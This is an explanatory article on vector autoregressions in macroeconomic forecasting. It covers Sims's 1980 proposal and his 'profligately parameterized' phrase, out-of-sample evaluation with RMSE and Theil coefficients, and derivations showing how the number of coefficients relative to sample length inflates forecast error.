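# Profligate parameterization in vector autoregressions and its cost in forecasting

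## Vector autoregressions and how their forecasts are judged

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model of several time series in which each series depends on its own past and on the past of every other series. Economists use VARs to forecast quantities such as output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and to study how they move together. Christopher Sims proposed VARs for macroeconomics in 1980 as an alternative to the large models then in use. They are now an essential forecasting tool in the field, and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (Clark and McCracken, 2013) cites many central bank studies that use them.

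A VAR needs little economic theory, but it has many coefficients, and their number grows with the square of the number of series. Economic records are often too short to estimate so many coefficients precisely, which can make the forecasts less accurate. Sims himself described the models he was recommending as "profligately parameterized."

### The model and its estimation

The simplest case has two series and one lag. OTexts' *12.3 Vector autoregressions*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, takes consumer spending and disposable income as its example. Higher income leads people to spend more, and higher spending in turn raises incomes, so neither series is purely a cause of the other. Let y₁(t) be the growth of consumption in quarter t and y₂(t) the growth of income. The VAR is then a pair of equations:

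y₁(t) = c₁ + a₁₁ y₁(t−1) + a₁₂ y₂(t−1) + e₁(t)

y₂(t) = c₂ + a₂₁ y₁(t−1) + a₂₂ y₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

The c's are constants. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much last quarter's income growth contributes to the prediction of this quarter's consumption growth, and the other a's have similar meanings. The e's are shocks, the part of each series that the past does not predict. They average zero and are uncorrelated across quarters, though the two shocks in the same quarter may well be correlated. Only past values of the series appear on the right-hand side, so anyone who knows the coefficients can forecast the next quarter as soon as this quarter's figures are out.

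With n series and p lags, it is easier to stack the series into one column, y(t), and write

y(t) = c + A₁ y(t−1) + A₂ y(t−2) + … + Aₚ y(t−p) + e(t)

Each A is an n × n table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j of A₂, for example, gives the effect on series i of series j's value two periods earlier. The equation for series i uses row i of every table plus a constant, so it has k = np + 1 coefficients.

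In an unrestricted VAR every lag of every series enters every equation, and the data alone determine all the coefficients. The usual method is ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors within the sample as small as possible. For one equation and T periods of data, let y be the column of T values to explain, and let X be a table with T rows and k columns, each row holding a 1 and all the lagged values for that period. The least-squares estimate is

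b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

The table X is the same for all n equations. When the shocks of different equations are correlated, a statistician can normally get more precise estimates by treating the equations as one system. But when the regressors are identical, the system estimate equals the one from separate least squares, as the second text in Reed College's *Reading on VARs* (2017) explains. The two estimates generally differ once a forecaster drops different variables from different equations.

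The first text in the same reading, a textbook chapter, has a worked example of a VAR with four lags of two US series, the unemployment rate and the change in the inflation rate, using data from 1982 to 2004. In the unemployment equation, the four coefficients on past inflation changes lie between −0.007 and 0.005, with standard errors (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.014 to 0.018. A joint test provides no evidence that any of the four differs from zero (the p-value is 0.96), but an unrestricted VAR still includes all four. They did little harm here, since the model's forecast of unemployment for the first quarter of 2005 was 5.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%.

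### Forecasts several periods ahead

To forecast one period ahead, the forecaster puts the latest data into the estimated equations and sets the shocks to zero, their average value. Forecasting two periods ahead requires next period's values, which are not yet known, so the forecaster uses the one-period-ahead forecasts instead. The forecaster repeats this step for as many periods as needed.

As an invented example, suppose least squares gives the forecasting equations 1 + 0.5y₁ + 0.2y₂ for the first series and 0.5 + 0.1y₁ + 0.8y₂ for the second, and the latest values are y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 5. The forecasts for the next period are 3.0 and 4.7. Putting these forecasts into the same equations gives 3.44 and 4.56 for the period after.

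This iteration also carries forward any error in the coefficients. Suppose a single series has no constant and a true coefficient of 0.8 on its own last value, but a short sample yields an estimate of 0.9. The forecast one period ahead is then 90% of the current value when it should be 80%. Eight periods ahead, it is 43% (0.9⁸) when it should be 17% (0.8⁸).

A forecaster can avoid iterating by estimating a separate regression for each horizon, with the value h periods later on the left and today's data on the right. Clark and McCracken call the resulting forecasts direct and report that iterated ones are more common in work with VARs. Direct forecasts may do better when the VAR describes the data sufficiently poorly.

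### Overfitting

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. A model with enough coefficients can overfit, which means that it fits the random variation in a sample as well as the lasting patterns. The random variation will not recur.

hpc.social's *R squared is bigger better* fits polynomials to the thirteen US census population counts from 1900 to 2020, and the fit improves as the degree rises. If we fit the curves to only the first twelve counts, we can compare their predictions for 2020 with the actual count of 331 million. A straight line, with two coefficients, predicts 314 million. A quadratic, with three, predicts 342 million, which is somewhat closer. A polynomial of degree eleven has twelve coefficients, as many as there are counts, so it passes through every count exactly, but it predicts about minus 1.5 billion. To hit every point, the curve has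 to bend around irregularities such as the 1930s, when the population grew by only 8.5 million after growing by 17.5 million in the previous decade, and those bends carry it far from the actual population after 2010.

In the same way, a VAR equation with as many coefficients as periods of data will generally fit every period perfectly, whatever the data are. Few forecasters use that many, but Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, notes that adding a coefficient always improves the fit within the sample, so forecasters cannot use that fit to decide when to stop.

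### Testing forecasts on data the model has not seen

Forecasters therefore judge a VAR by its out-of-sample forecasts, meaning forecasts of data not used in the estimation. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, give a typical example. Their VAR uses four lags each of US inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the US central bank steers. They estimated it on data from 1960 up to a given quarter and forecast two, four and eight quarters ahead. They then added one more quarter of data and repeated both steps, continuing through 1985 to 2000.

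Moving the date forward reduces the influence of luck on the results. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that with a single starting date, one outlier or sudden shift in the level of a series can make a poor model look better than a good one. Stock and Watson's estimation sample grew with each step. Some forecasters instead use a window of fixed length, dropping the oldest period whenever they add a new one. This leaves less data for each estimate but discards history that may no longer apply.

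The procedure yields a list of forecast errors for each series and each horizon. The usual summary is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For N forecasts at one horizon,

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (actual value − forecast)² ]

The RMSE is in the same units as the series, so an RMSE of 0.5 for unemployment means errors of around half a percentage point. Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 have an average size of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.4.

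An RMSE is hard to judge without a benchmark, since some series are much harder to predict than others. The most common benchmark in early work on VARs was the "no-change" forecast, which uses the latest value as the prediction for every future period. The Theil coefficient, or Theil's U, is the model's RMSE divided by the RMSE of the no-change forecast over the same periods. A value of 0.8 means that the model's RMSE was 20% smaller than that of the no-change forecast, and a value above 1 means that it was larger.

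The name can mislead, because Theil's work gave rise to two coefficients. Studies of VAR forecasts generally report the ratio of the forecast error to the error of a no-change forecast. The other coefficient always lies between 0 and 1, so a value just below 1 doesn't show that the forecasts beat a benchmark. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* shows that this second coefficient can even rank two sets of forecasts in the wrong order.

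Stock and Watson published RMSEs for three methods: no change, their VAR, and an autoregression, which predicts each series from four lags of that series alone. Dividing by the no-change figures gives these Theil coefficients:

| Series | Model | 2 quarters ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | VAR | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | Autoregression | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
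| Unemployment | VAR | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Unemployment | Autoregression | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Interest rate | VAR | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Interest rate | Autoregression | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The VAR was clearly better than the autoregression at forecasting the interest rate, and unemployment two years ahead. In the other cases the two were close, and for inflation over two years neither beat a forecast of no change. The autoregression is often the harder benchmark to beat. It also has few coefficients, and if a VAR cannot beat it, the other series have not improved the forecast.

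This VAR was small, with 13 coefficients in each equation and about 100 quarters of data when the test began. Larger unrestricted systems have done much worse. In a seven-series VAR that Litterman tested on the early 1970s, the Theil coefficient for output growth one quarter ahead was 1.89.

Small differences in RMSE deserve some caution. Sixteen years hold only 64 quarters, and two-year-ahead forecasts made in neighbouring quarters cover mostly the same events, so their errors tend to be similar. Estima's *Forecast Performance*, the documentation of a widely used forecasting program, warns that a lower RMSE in one sample may not reflect a real difference between two methods. The purpose of forecast comparisons is also disputed. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that economists who want to compare models rather than forecasts have simpler and more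 compelling methods that use the full sample. That is a fair point about choosing between theories, but it matters less when the question is how large a model's forecast errors are.

### Past data and real time

Stock and Watson ran their exercise around 2001, imitating what a forecaster could have done in 1985 or 1990. They acknowledge that the imitation was imperfect, because they used statistical agencies' revised figures for inflation and unemployment, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

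Hindsight can also enter through the design of the model, and this is harder to correct. An economist who builds a model in 1985 and tests it on the 1970s knows about the oil shocks. Litterman observes that by then most conventional models had detailed energy sectors, which were very useful for "forecasting" the 1970s but which nobody had been using at the time. His own forecasts are another example. From May 1980 he issued one every month from a VAR estimated with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs about the coefficients. The model did worst on the GNP deflator, a broad price index. In 1985 he found that adding the exchange value of the dollar and a measure of stock prices would have cut the RMSE of its one-year-ahead forecasts of the deflator by 32%. He added both variables to the model, but did not count the improvement in its favour when comparing it with commercial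 forecasters, whose errors were already on record.

Forecasts published in real time avoid this problem because forecasters cannot adjust them afterwards, but they are scarce. Litterman's five years of monthly forecasts provided 60 observations at the shortest horizon and 38 at the longest, and he describes even these as a small and correlated sample. Most of the evidence on VARs therefore comes from retrospective tests. These tests are good for comparing methods on the same data, but less reliable for judging how accurate any of them would have been in use.

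### Why economic samples are short

Most of the main series on output are quarterly, so forty years of data make 160 rows in the table X. Forecasters cannot run an experiment to get more rows, and going further back in time brings in data from an economy with different institutions and policies.

Litterman argues that counting quarters understates the shortage. Over the horizons that forecasters care about, much of the movement in output, employment and prices comes from the business cycle, the irregular alternation of expansions and recessions. Forecasters therefore mainly need to learn how cycles unfold, so the relevant number of observations is the number of cycles. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), in its chronology *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, puts the average length of a US cycle between 1945 and 2020 at about 75 months. An older version of the chronology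 counts eleven cycles between 1945 and 2009, and the recession of early 2020 completed a twelfth.

More data of the same kind does not help much when there are few business cycles to learn from. Switching from quarterly to monthly figures triples the number of observations but adds no recessions, and a database with thousands of series still covers the same dozen cycles, because the series rise and fall together. Litterman's seven-series VAR used 127 quarters of data, from 1948 to the autumn of 1979. At the average cycle length, that is about five cycles, and each equation had 43 coefficients to estimate by least squares.

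## What Sims meant by "profligately parameterized" models

A forecaster with about five business cycles of data and 43 coefficients in each equation has good reason to want shorter equations. Sims recommended long ones anyway, because he thought economists were leaving variables out of theirs on false grounds. In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) attacked the large structural models that governments then used for forecasting and policy. A structural model has a separate equation for each kind of economic behaviour, such as consumption or the demand for money, and its builders use economic theory to decide which variables to include in each equation and which to leave out.

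### The restrictions Sims called incredible

Records of the price and quantity of grain show only where supply and demand met each year, and many pairs of supply and demand curves could have produced them. An economist can tell the curves apart by assuming that the weather affects supply but not demand, so that good and bad harvests trace out the demand curve. This assumption is an identifying restriction, specifically a zero restriction, because it sets the coefficient on weather in the demand equation to zero.

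Sims accepted the grain example, but he objected that a large model needs many such restrictions and economic theory supplies only a few, so model builders had added others that nobody had good reason to believe. He called the resulting identification "incredible" and gave three main reasons.

Model builders wrote their equations one at a time. Households divide one budget between meat and shoes, so in principle a price that affects demand for one belongs in the equation for the other. Leaving out the price of shoes may be sensible in a study of meat alone, but a hundred such omissions together can produce a bad system of equations.

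They also relied on knowing how many lags to include, which nobody does. Michio Hatanaka had shown that without this knowledge, extra lags of a variable no longer help to identify an equation. The model then needs variables that are truly exogenous, meaning determined outside the system. One version of the FRB-MIT model of the US economy treated more than 90 variables as exogenous, but Sims thought many of them, perhaps most, were treated this way by default. The volume of exports was on the list because explaining it would have taken too much work, and the Federal Reserve's discount rate because it is a policy variable, even though policy responds to the economy.

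The last reason was expectations. Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up on coffee before the price rises, so Brazilian weather can affect American demand as well as supply. It may therefore belong in an equation for American coffee demand, even though it seems safe to leave out.

### Why false restrictions can still help a forecast

Sims described the large models as useful tools for forecasting and policy analysis, even though they were built on false assumptions. He gave two reasons why they could still work. First, a forecast does not normally require the economist to tell supply from demand. Second, in a model with many coefficients, restricted estimates can easily give smaller forecast errors than unrestricted ones, even when the restrictions are false.

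Suppose a coefficient is really 0.05, and a short sample would yield an estimate with a standard error of 0.15. Fixing the coefficient at zero gives an error of 0.05, while estimating it would typically give an error about three times as large. Very false restrictions do make forecasts worse, but Sims supposed that model builders usually notice and remove them because they make the model fit the data poorly. Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, describes this as Sims's conjecture about why the models of the day forecast tolerably well.

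So the paper that recommended VARs to macroeconomists also contains the main argument for restricting them. Sims objected to the existing restrictions mainly because economists cannot use a model with false assumptions built into it to choose between theories. He also suspected that choosing restrictions more systematically would produce better forecasts.

### The phrase in its setting

Statisticians usually praise a model for being parsimonious, meaning that it has no more coefficients than it needs. Sims played on this term when he described his own proposal as "a general strategy for estimating profligately (as opposed to parsimoniously) parameterized macromodels." He noted that economists were frustrated by how little information their time series contained, and suggested that this was why nobody had tried much less parsimonious models. One might expect such a model to produce many statistically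 insignificant coefficients and worse forecasts.

Sims used "unrestricted" to mean "without restrictions based on supposed a priori knowledge," and he considered some other limits essential, at least on the number of lags. He proposed that economists first summarise the data with a model whose limits were openly arbitrary, and whose number of coefficients depended on the sample size or on the data themselves. They would then test hypotheses with economic content, and could use those that did well to restrict the model further. These restrictions would come after a look at the data, whereas the builders of structural models had imposed theirs beforehand.

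### The model with 144 coefficients

Sims estimated one such model for the United States and another for West Germany. The six quarterly series were the money supply, real gross national product (GNP), unemployment, wages, the price level and import prices. With four lags of six series in each of six equations, each model had 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 lag coefficients, not counting the terms for trends and, in the German case, seasons. The US data ran from 1949 to 1975, or 108 quarters, and the German data from 1958 to 1976, or 76 quarters. Each equation had 24 lag coefficients, so there were between three and five quarters of data per coefficient.

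Sims chose four lags by testing them against eight. Going from eight to four sets 144 coefficients to zero, and the test checks whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain. The chi-squared statistics, each with 144 degrees of freedom, were 166.09 for the United States and 142.53 for West Germany. He gave the significance levels as about 0.20 and 0.50, so the test did not reject four lags for either country.

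This is fairly weak evidence that four lags are enough. An equation with eight lags has 48 lag coefficients to estimate from only 76 quarters, and a test with so few spare observations can easily miss real effects. Sims warned that the usual theory behind such tests is unreliable when the number of restrictions is close to the number of spare observations. He also adjusted his statistics in favour of the restriction. That was cautious for most of his tests, where he rejected the restriction anyway, but here it made the shorter lag easier to accept.

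Sims used the model to describe the two economies and to test theories about them. One test was whether output, unemployment and relative prices move independently of past money and past price levels, as they would under one version of the theory that people form expectations rationally and markets always clear. He rejected this for both countries, at a significance level of about 0.01 for West Germany and below 0.001 for the United States. He did not print the 144 coefficients. The estimates on successive lags tended to swing up and down, and they were so correlated with one another that their individual standard errors were uninformative. Instead, he traced how the whole system responds to a shock in one series, and found those responses fairly smooth and open to economic interpretation.

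The paper has no out-of-sample forecasts, so the first profligately parameterized VAR was untested as a forecasting model when Sims published it. He did calculate how large its forecast errors would be if the estimated coefficients were exactly right, and added that actual errors would be "substantially bigger" because the coefficients were not exact.

### How the phrase came to sound like a criticism

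Sims did not intend "profligately parameterized" as a criticism of VARs, though people now often read it that way and parts of his paper support that reading. He wrote that if every series can influence every other without restriction, the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series and "quickly exhausts degrees of freedom." Degrees of freedom here are the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in an equation. With four lags, each equation in a system of 27 series would have 108 lag coefficients, so 108 quarters of data would leave no degrees of freedom.

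Sims also thought that VARs had a long way to go before they could compete with the large structural models at forecasting. He wrote that even his six-series system would probably forecast substantially better, especially over long horizons, if something more than least squares were used to estimate its 144 coefficients.

Later writers generally use the term overparameterization, which does imply a fault. Litterman attributed the poor forecasts of his unrestricted seven-series VAR to "overparameterization." *Var Forecasting Models of the Australian Economy*, a 1988 Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, warns that in over-parameterised models noise from distant lags and unrelated series can obscure the signals that matter. This diagnosis is still standard. Katz and Weiss (2025), in *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models*, list over-parameterization among the critical challenges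 for VARs with many series.

Later accounts also tend not to connect the problem with Sims, who posed it. *VARX-L* (2015), a paper on methods for large VARs, says that Sims popularised the VAR, that unrestricted VARs forecast inaccurately because they have too many coefficients, and that efforts to reduce the number began shortly afterwards. This history is roughly right, but a reader could easily miss that Sims had called for such efforts in 1980.

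### The remedies Sims named

Sims wrote that systems larger than his own would need some further constraint, and that the best choice of constraint was "very much an open problem." He suggested two directions.

One was the index model, in which a few common indexes account for how the series move together, so the economist need not estimate a separate effect of each series on every other. Sims had already worked on this with Thomas Sargent in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory* (1977). By 1980 he was trying to apply the method to larger systems.

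The other was Bayesian estimation, which did not yet exist for VARs. Robert Shiller and Edward Leamer had used prior distributions to estimate the effects of one variable on another over many lags. Sims thought it worthwhile "to try to invent" something similar for whole systems, though he saw no obvious way to extend their methods. Litterman soon worked out a method in his University of Minnesota thesis, which Sims supervised, as Christiano recounts. The resulting Minnesota prior pulls each equation toward a random walk.

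An index model limits how series can be related, and a prior builds in a belief that most effects are small, which can be revised in light of the data. Both remedies restrict the model heavily, so Sims did not object to restrictions as such, but neither requires the economist to claim that Brazilian weather has no effect on American coffee buyers. According to Christiano, Sims was making clear by 1989 that the ideal forecasting model would be based on a fully explicit economic theory and would also have few coefficients. He had proposed VARs because no credible model of that kind was available.

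### The forecasting argument in four premises

The case against using unrestricted VARs for forecasting has grown out of these remarks and the work that followed. It rests on four premises:

1. Each series added to a VAR adds coefficients to every equation, while the sample stays the same length.
2. Errors in the estimated coefficients pass into the forecasts.
3. Most effects of one series on another are small, so restricting them costs less accuracy than it saves.
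4. Estimation error from having so many coefficients, more than anything else, explains why unrestricted VARs forecast badly.

The first two are mathematical. A seventh series in Sims's model would add four coefficients to each of the six existing equations and require a new equation with 28, raising the total from 144 to 196 without adding any quarters of data. The link from coefficients to forecasts is algebraic. Even if the model is correct, the error of a forecast one quarter ahead is the unpredictable shock plus the errors in the coefficients multiplied by the latest data.

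The last two premises are empirical and could be false even though the mathematics is right. Litterman assumed in his prior that effects between series are mostly small. Sims calculated how much of the forecast error in each series came from its own shocks and how much from shocks to the other five. Only US money and German prices owed more than half of it to their own shocks at every horizon he reported, and he concluded that the interactions between the series were strong. Strong interactions are compatible with small individual effects, because a shock can spread across a system over several years through many small coefficients. His calculation also relied on the same imprecise estimates, and as he noted, sampling error alone can make a series look more dependent on others than it is. The argument depends on how large each effect is relative to the error in estimating it, and that ratio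 changes with the length of the sample. An effect that is better ignored with 100 quarters of data may be worth estimating with 1,000.

The claim about the main cause is the hardest to establish. Estima's *VAR* page states flatly that overparameterization "causes large out-of-sample forecast errors." It refers to Ray Fair's 1979 comparison of several models, including an unrestricted VAR. Litterman gave the same explanation for the improvement from his prior. But a prior that pulls forecasts toward a random walk might also help for other reasons, for instance if the relationships between the series had changed since the early part of the sample.

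Sims had found signs of such a change. He tested whether his equations still held after 1971 and rejected stability for both countries, at significance levels of 0.003 for West Germany and below 0.0001 for the United States. Most of the instability was in the import price equation, around the commodity boom of 1973–74. For the other five equations jointly, the levels were 0.15 for West Germany and 0.07 for the United States. He could not tell whether the coefficients had shifted or a few quarters had been unusual, and he thought that with so many coefficients to estimate, nobody could tell without longer data series than existed then.

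## From the number of coefficients to the size of the forecast error

Sims had too many coefficients and too few quarters of data to tell whether his equations had changed. Having too little data for the number of coefficients also makes forecasts less accurate. Under some simplifying assumptions, a short formula gives the size of this loss from the number of coefficients in each equation and the number of periods in the sample.

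### Counting the coefficients

A VAR with n series and p lags has an n × n matrix of coefficients for each lag, or n²p lag coefficients in total, plus n constants. The forecaster also needs a variance for each series' shock and a covariance for each pair of shocks, which adds n(n + 1)/2 terms.

| System | Lag coefficients | Constants | Variances and covariances | Coefficients per equation (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
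| 7 series, 6 lags | 294 | 7 | 28 | 43 |
| 10 series, 6 lags | 600 | 10 | 55 | 61 |
| 126 series, 12 lags | 190,512 | 126 | 8,001 | 1,513 |

The first system is Litterman's, with 301 coefficients including the constants. The second is from *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (Doan, Litterman and Sims, 1983), which models monthly series such as output, prices, stock prices and federal spending. The third is a hypothetical VAR for a large monthly database. A forecaster would need just over 126 years of data to have as many months as each equation has coefficients.

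The variances and covariances do not affect the forecasts themselves, only the margin of error around them.

The total number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series, but the harm to each forecast one period ahead does not. Going from 7 series to 14, with six lags, raises the total from 301 to 1,190, almost four times as many. However, the forecast of inflation comes from the inflation equation alone, where the number of coefficients only about doubles, from 43 to 85. The added series also bring their own data. The whole system has nk coefficients and nT observations, so the ratio of coefficients to observations is k/T, just as it is in each equation.

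This ratio can be lower in a system with more coefficients. Litterman's full sample had 121 usable quarters after the first six supplied the initial lags, so k/T was 0.36. Doan and colleagues had twice as many coefficients in total but about 417 usable months, so their ratio was 0.15. Their advantage is smaller than it looks, since switching to monthly data adds no business cycles. Sims's two models had 144 lag coefficients each, but the ratio was about 0.23 for the United States and 0.33 for West Germany, where he had fewer quarters.

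### What estimation error adds to a forecast

Take one equation of a VAR and write it as y = x′β + e. Here x is the column of k regressors (a 1 and all the lagged values), β holds the true coefficients, and e is a shock with variance σ². The forecaster does not know β and uses the least-squares estimate b, so the forecast is x′b and its error is

y − x′b = e − x′(b − β)

The first part is the new shock, which nobody could have predicted. The second is the estimation error in each coefficient multiplied by the current value of its regressor. We can find the average squared error in four steps.

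1. Square the error and take its average. The new shock is unrelated to anything that happened earlier, so the product of the two parts averages zero. This leaves σ² plus the average of [x′(b − β)]².

2. Find where the estimation error comes from. Substituting the model into the least-squares formula gives b − β = (X′X)⁻¹X′ε, where ε is the column of the T shocks in the sample. The estimation error is therefore a weighted sum of past shocks. If we treat the regressors as fixed, its variances and covariances are σ²(X′X)⁻¹.

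3. Put this into the forecast. For a given x, the average of [x′(b − β)]² is σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x. In a large sample X′X is close to TQ, where Q is the table of average squares and products of the regressors, so this is about (σ²/T) × x′Q⁻¹x.

4. Average over the values that x may take. If the regressors are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, then x′Q⁻¹x is the sum of k squares, which averages k. It also averages k when the regressors are correlated, because we can always recombine them into uncorrelated ones without changing the forecast.

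The expected squared forecast error is therefore approximately

σ²(1 + k/T)

*Appendix for Chapter 24*, part of an online econometrics textbook, gives the same derivation line by line for an ordinary regression. In *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*, a chapter of a 2005 textbook, Lütkepohl shows the equivalent result for a whole VAR, that having to estimate the coefficients multiplies the variances of the one-period-ahead forecast errors by (T + k)/T.

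According to the formula, each coefficient adds σ²/T to the expected squared error, whatever its true size. Estimating an effect that is really zero therefore adds as much error as estimating a large one, but with no offsetting improvement in the forecast.

Having many coefficients also does little harm if the sample is long enough. *Prediction with Many Regressors and Big Data*, from the same online textbook, gives an example with 1,966 observations. With 38 predictors, estimation error adds only about 2% to the expected squared error. Adding powers of the predictors and their interactions raises the number of predictors to 817, and estimation error then adds about 40%.

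Economic series are highly correlated with their own past and with each other. This makes the individual coefficients less precise, as Sims found, but their errors tend to offset one another in the forecast. Unemployment, for example, is usually nearly the same in consecutive quarters, so the sample contains little information about how to divide an effect between two lags. The division also matters little for the forecast if unemployment was nearly the same in the last two quarters. Estimating the coefficients still adds about kσ²/T to the expected squared forecast error, provided that the regressors go on moving together as they did in the sample. If they stop, the errors no longer offset and the forecast can be far off.

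These figures are averages, and a forecaster has only one sample. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026), a paper on models of sequences, shows that in large samples the extra error is distributed as σ²/T times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom for each coefficient. With 25 coefficients and 100 periods, the extra error averages 0.25σ², but in 95% of samples it would lie between about 0.13σ² and 0.41σ². The paper also adds up the extra error over all n series in a system. This sum grows with the square of n, because there are n forecasts and the extra error in each is roughly proportional to n.

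### Why the fit within the sample improves

The fit within the sample moves in the opposite direction, by the same amount. If a forecaster knew the true coefficients, the squared errors in the sample would add up to Tσ² on average. Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum, so it must do at least as well as the true ones. The improvement is (b − β)′X′X(b − β), which averages kσ². The average squared residual is therefore

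σ²(1 − k/T)

The mean squared forecast error exceeds the in-sample mean squared error by 2kσ²/T, and this gap measures the overfitting. With k = 25 coefficients and T = 100 periods, the gap is half the shock variance σ².

Statisticians usually correct for part of this gap by dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − k instead of T. This gives an estimate of σ², the variance of the shocks. The forecaster still has to multiply it by (T + k)/T to get the variance of the forecast errors.

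Lütkepohl's main example, a two-lag VAR of the growth rates of West German investment, income and consumption, shows both adjustments. Each equation has seven coefficients, estimated from 73 usable quarters up to 1978. In the investment equation, the root-mean-square residual is about 4.4 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the typical shock is 4.6 points, and allowing for estimation error raises the expected forecast error to 4.8. The differences are small because k/T is less than 0.1.

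### When coefficients nearly match observations

The formula σ²(1 + k/T) understates the expected squared error when k is a large fraction of T. Step 3 replaced X′X with its average, but the error depends on the inverse of X′X, and the average of an inverse is larger than the inverse of the average. Suppose a single regressor has a sum of squares of 50 in half of all samples and 150 in the other half. The inverse of the average, 100, is 0.010, but the average of 1/50 and 1/150 is 0.013. Samples in which the regressor varies little raise the error by more than samples in which it varies a lot reduce it.

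To estimate the effects of many regressors well, the forecaster needs every combination of them to have varied in the sample. As k approaches T, there is nearly always a combination that barely varied, so the estimate of its effect is very poor. In new data that combination varies as much as usual, and the forecast multiplies its movements by the poor estimate.

There is an exact formula for one special case. If the regressors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and are independent from one period to the next, the expected squared forecast error is

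σ²(1 + k/(T − k − 1))

Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove this in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) and credit Breiman and Freedman with deriving it in 1983. Their regression has no constant, but counting the constant as one more regressor barely changes the figures below. The table applies the formulas to a VAR with four lags and 100 usable quarters of data. The first three columns of results are in units of σ², and the last compares the RMSE with that of a forecaster who knows the true coefficients.

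| Series | k | Average squared residual | Squared forecast error, approximate | Squared forecast error, exact | RMSE relative to known coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 49 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 81 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 5.5 | 2.35 |
| 24 | 97 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 49.5 | 7.04 |
| 25 | 101 | 0 | no unique estimate | no unique estimate | no unique estimate |

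The expected squared forecast error is about four times as large for the system with twenty series as for the one with six, even though the larger system looks about four times as good judging by the residuals. The approximate formula is close to the exact one for three series, but for twenty series it gives only a third of the exact value.

The shock variance σ² is the same in every row of the table, which assumes that the added series don't help with prediction. Useful series would lower σ², but going from six series to twelve would reduce the forecast error only if σ² fell by about a third.

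With 99 or 100 coefficients, the expected squared error is infinite. The error in any one sample is finite, but very large errors are common enough that the average across samples does not converge. With 101 coefficients, X has more columns than rows, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Least squares alone does not determine which set to use, but a forecaster who adds a rule for choosing one can still produce forecasts, some of them good.

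Under the exact formula, a modest VAR with 25 coefficients per equation needs 276 quarters of data, or 69 years, to keep the increase in expected squared error to 10%. Litterman's equations, with 43 coefficients each, would need more than 118 years.

Lütkepohl's warning example is a VAR with three series and eight lags, which has 25 coefficients per equation but only 52 usable quarters of data. The approximate formula multiplies the variance of the forecast errors by 1.48, though Lütkepohl cautions that it may not be accurate in such a small sample. The exact formula for independent Gaussian regressors gives a factor of 1.96.

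### Why the formulas are only approximate for a VAR

A VAR does not meet the assumptions behind either formula, because its regressors are past values of the series it predicts. A shock in one quarter becomes part of the regressors in the next, so the derivation cannot treat them as fixed, and least squares estimates are no longer right on average. Lütkepohl simulated 1,000 histories, each with 30 usable periods, from a VAR with two series and two lags. The true coefficient of each series on its own previous value was 0.5, but the estimates averaged 0.41 for one series and 0.44 for the other.

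The forecast also starts from the latest values of the series, which depend on the same shocks that caused the estimation errors. Step 4 assumed that x and b were independent. Lütkepohl explains that this is nearly true in a long sample, because the forecast uses only the last p periods, which have little influence on the estimates. Those periods have more influence in a short sample.

Economic series also tend to move slowly. The exact formula assumes that the regressors are independent from one period to the next, but this quarter's unemployment rate is usually close to last quarter's. A hundred quarters of such data can easily contain only a few large swings, so X′X can be much further from its average than it would be with independent data.

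Lütkepohl used the artificial histories to test the approximate formula, checking whether intervals designed to contain the next value 95% of the time did so. Intervals based on the true shock variance, with no allowance for estimation error, contained it 92.6% of the time for the first series and 91.8% for the second. Multiplying the variance by (T + k)/T, here 35/30, raised these figures to 94.4% and 94.1%. Forecasters also have to estimate the shock variance and the factor from the data. When Lütkepohl did this, the adjusted intervals contained the next value 93.4% and 92.7% of the time. With 100 periods, even the unadjusted intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

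The formula worked well in this case, but the case was an easy one. Each equation had only five coefficients, and the effects of shocks died out fairly quickly. Many macroeconomic series are closer to a random walk, in which the effects of shocks never die out. Lütkepohl cites Nankervis and Savin, who studied a single series with one lag and found that the usual theory for testing the coefficient is least reliable when the series is close to a random walk, especially with fewer than 100 observations. For large VARs of persistent series, the figures in the table are best read as a rough guide.

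### Errors at longer horizons

Clark and McCracken note that iterated forecasts are a much more complicated function of the estimated coefficients than direct forecasts are, because they depend on powers of those coefficients. As a result, errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. In the earlier example of a single series with a true coefficient of 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 raised the eight-period-ahead forecast from 17% of the current value to 43%. An estimate of 0.7 would lower it to 6%. If 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely, the estimate is right on average, but the forecast averages 24%, which is too high.

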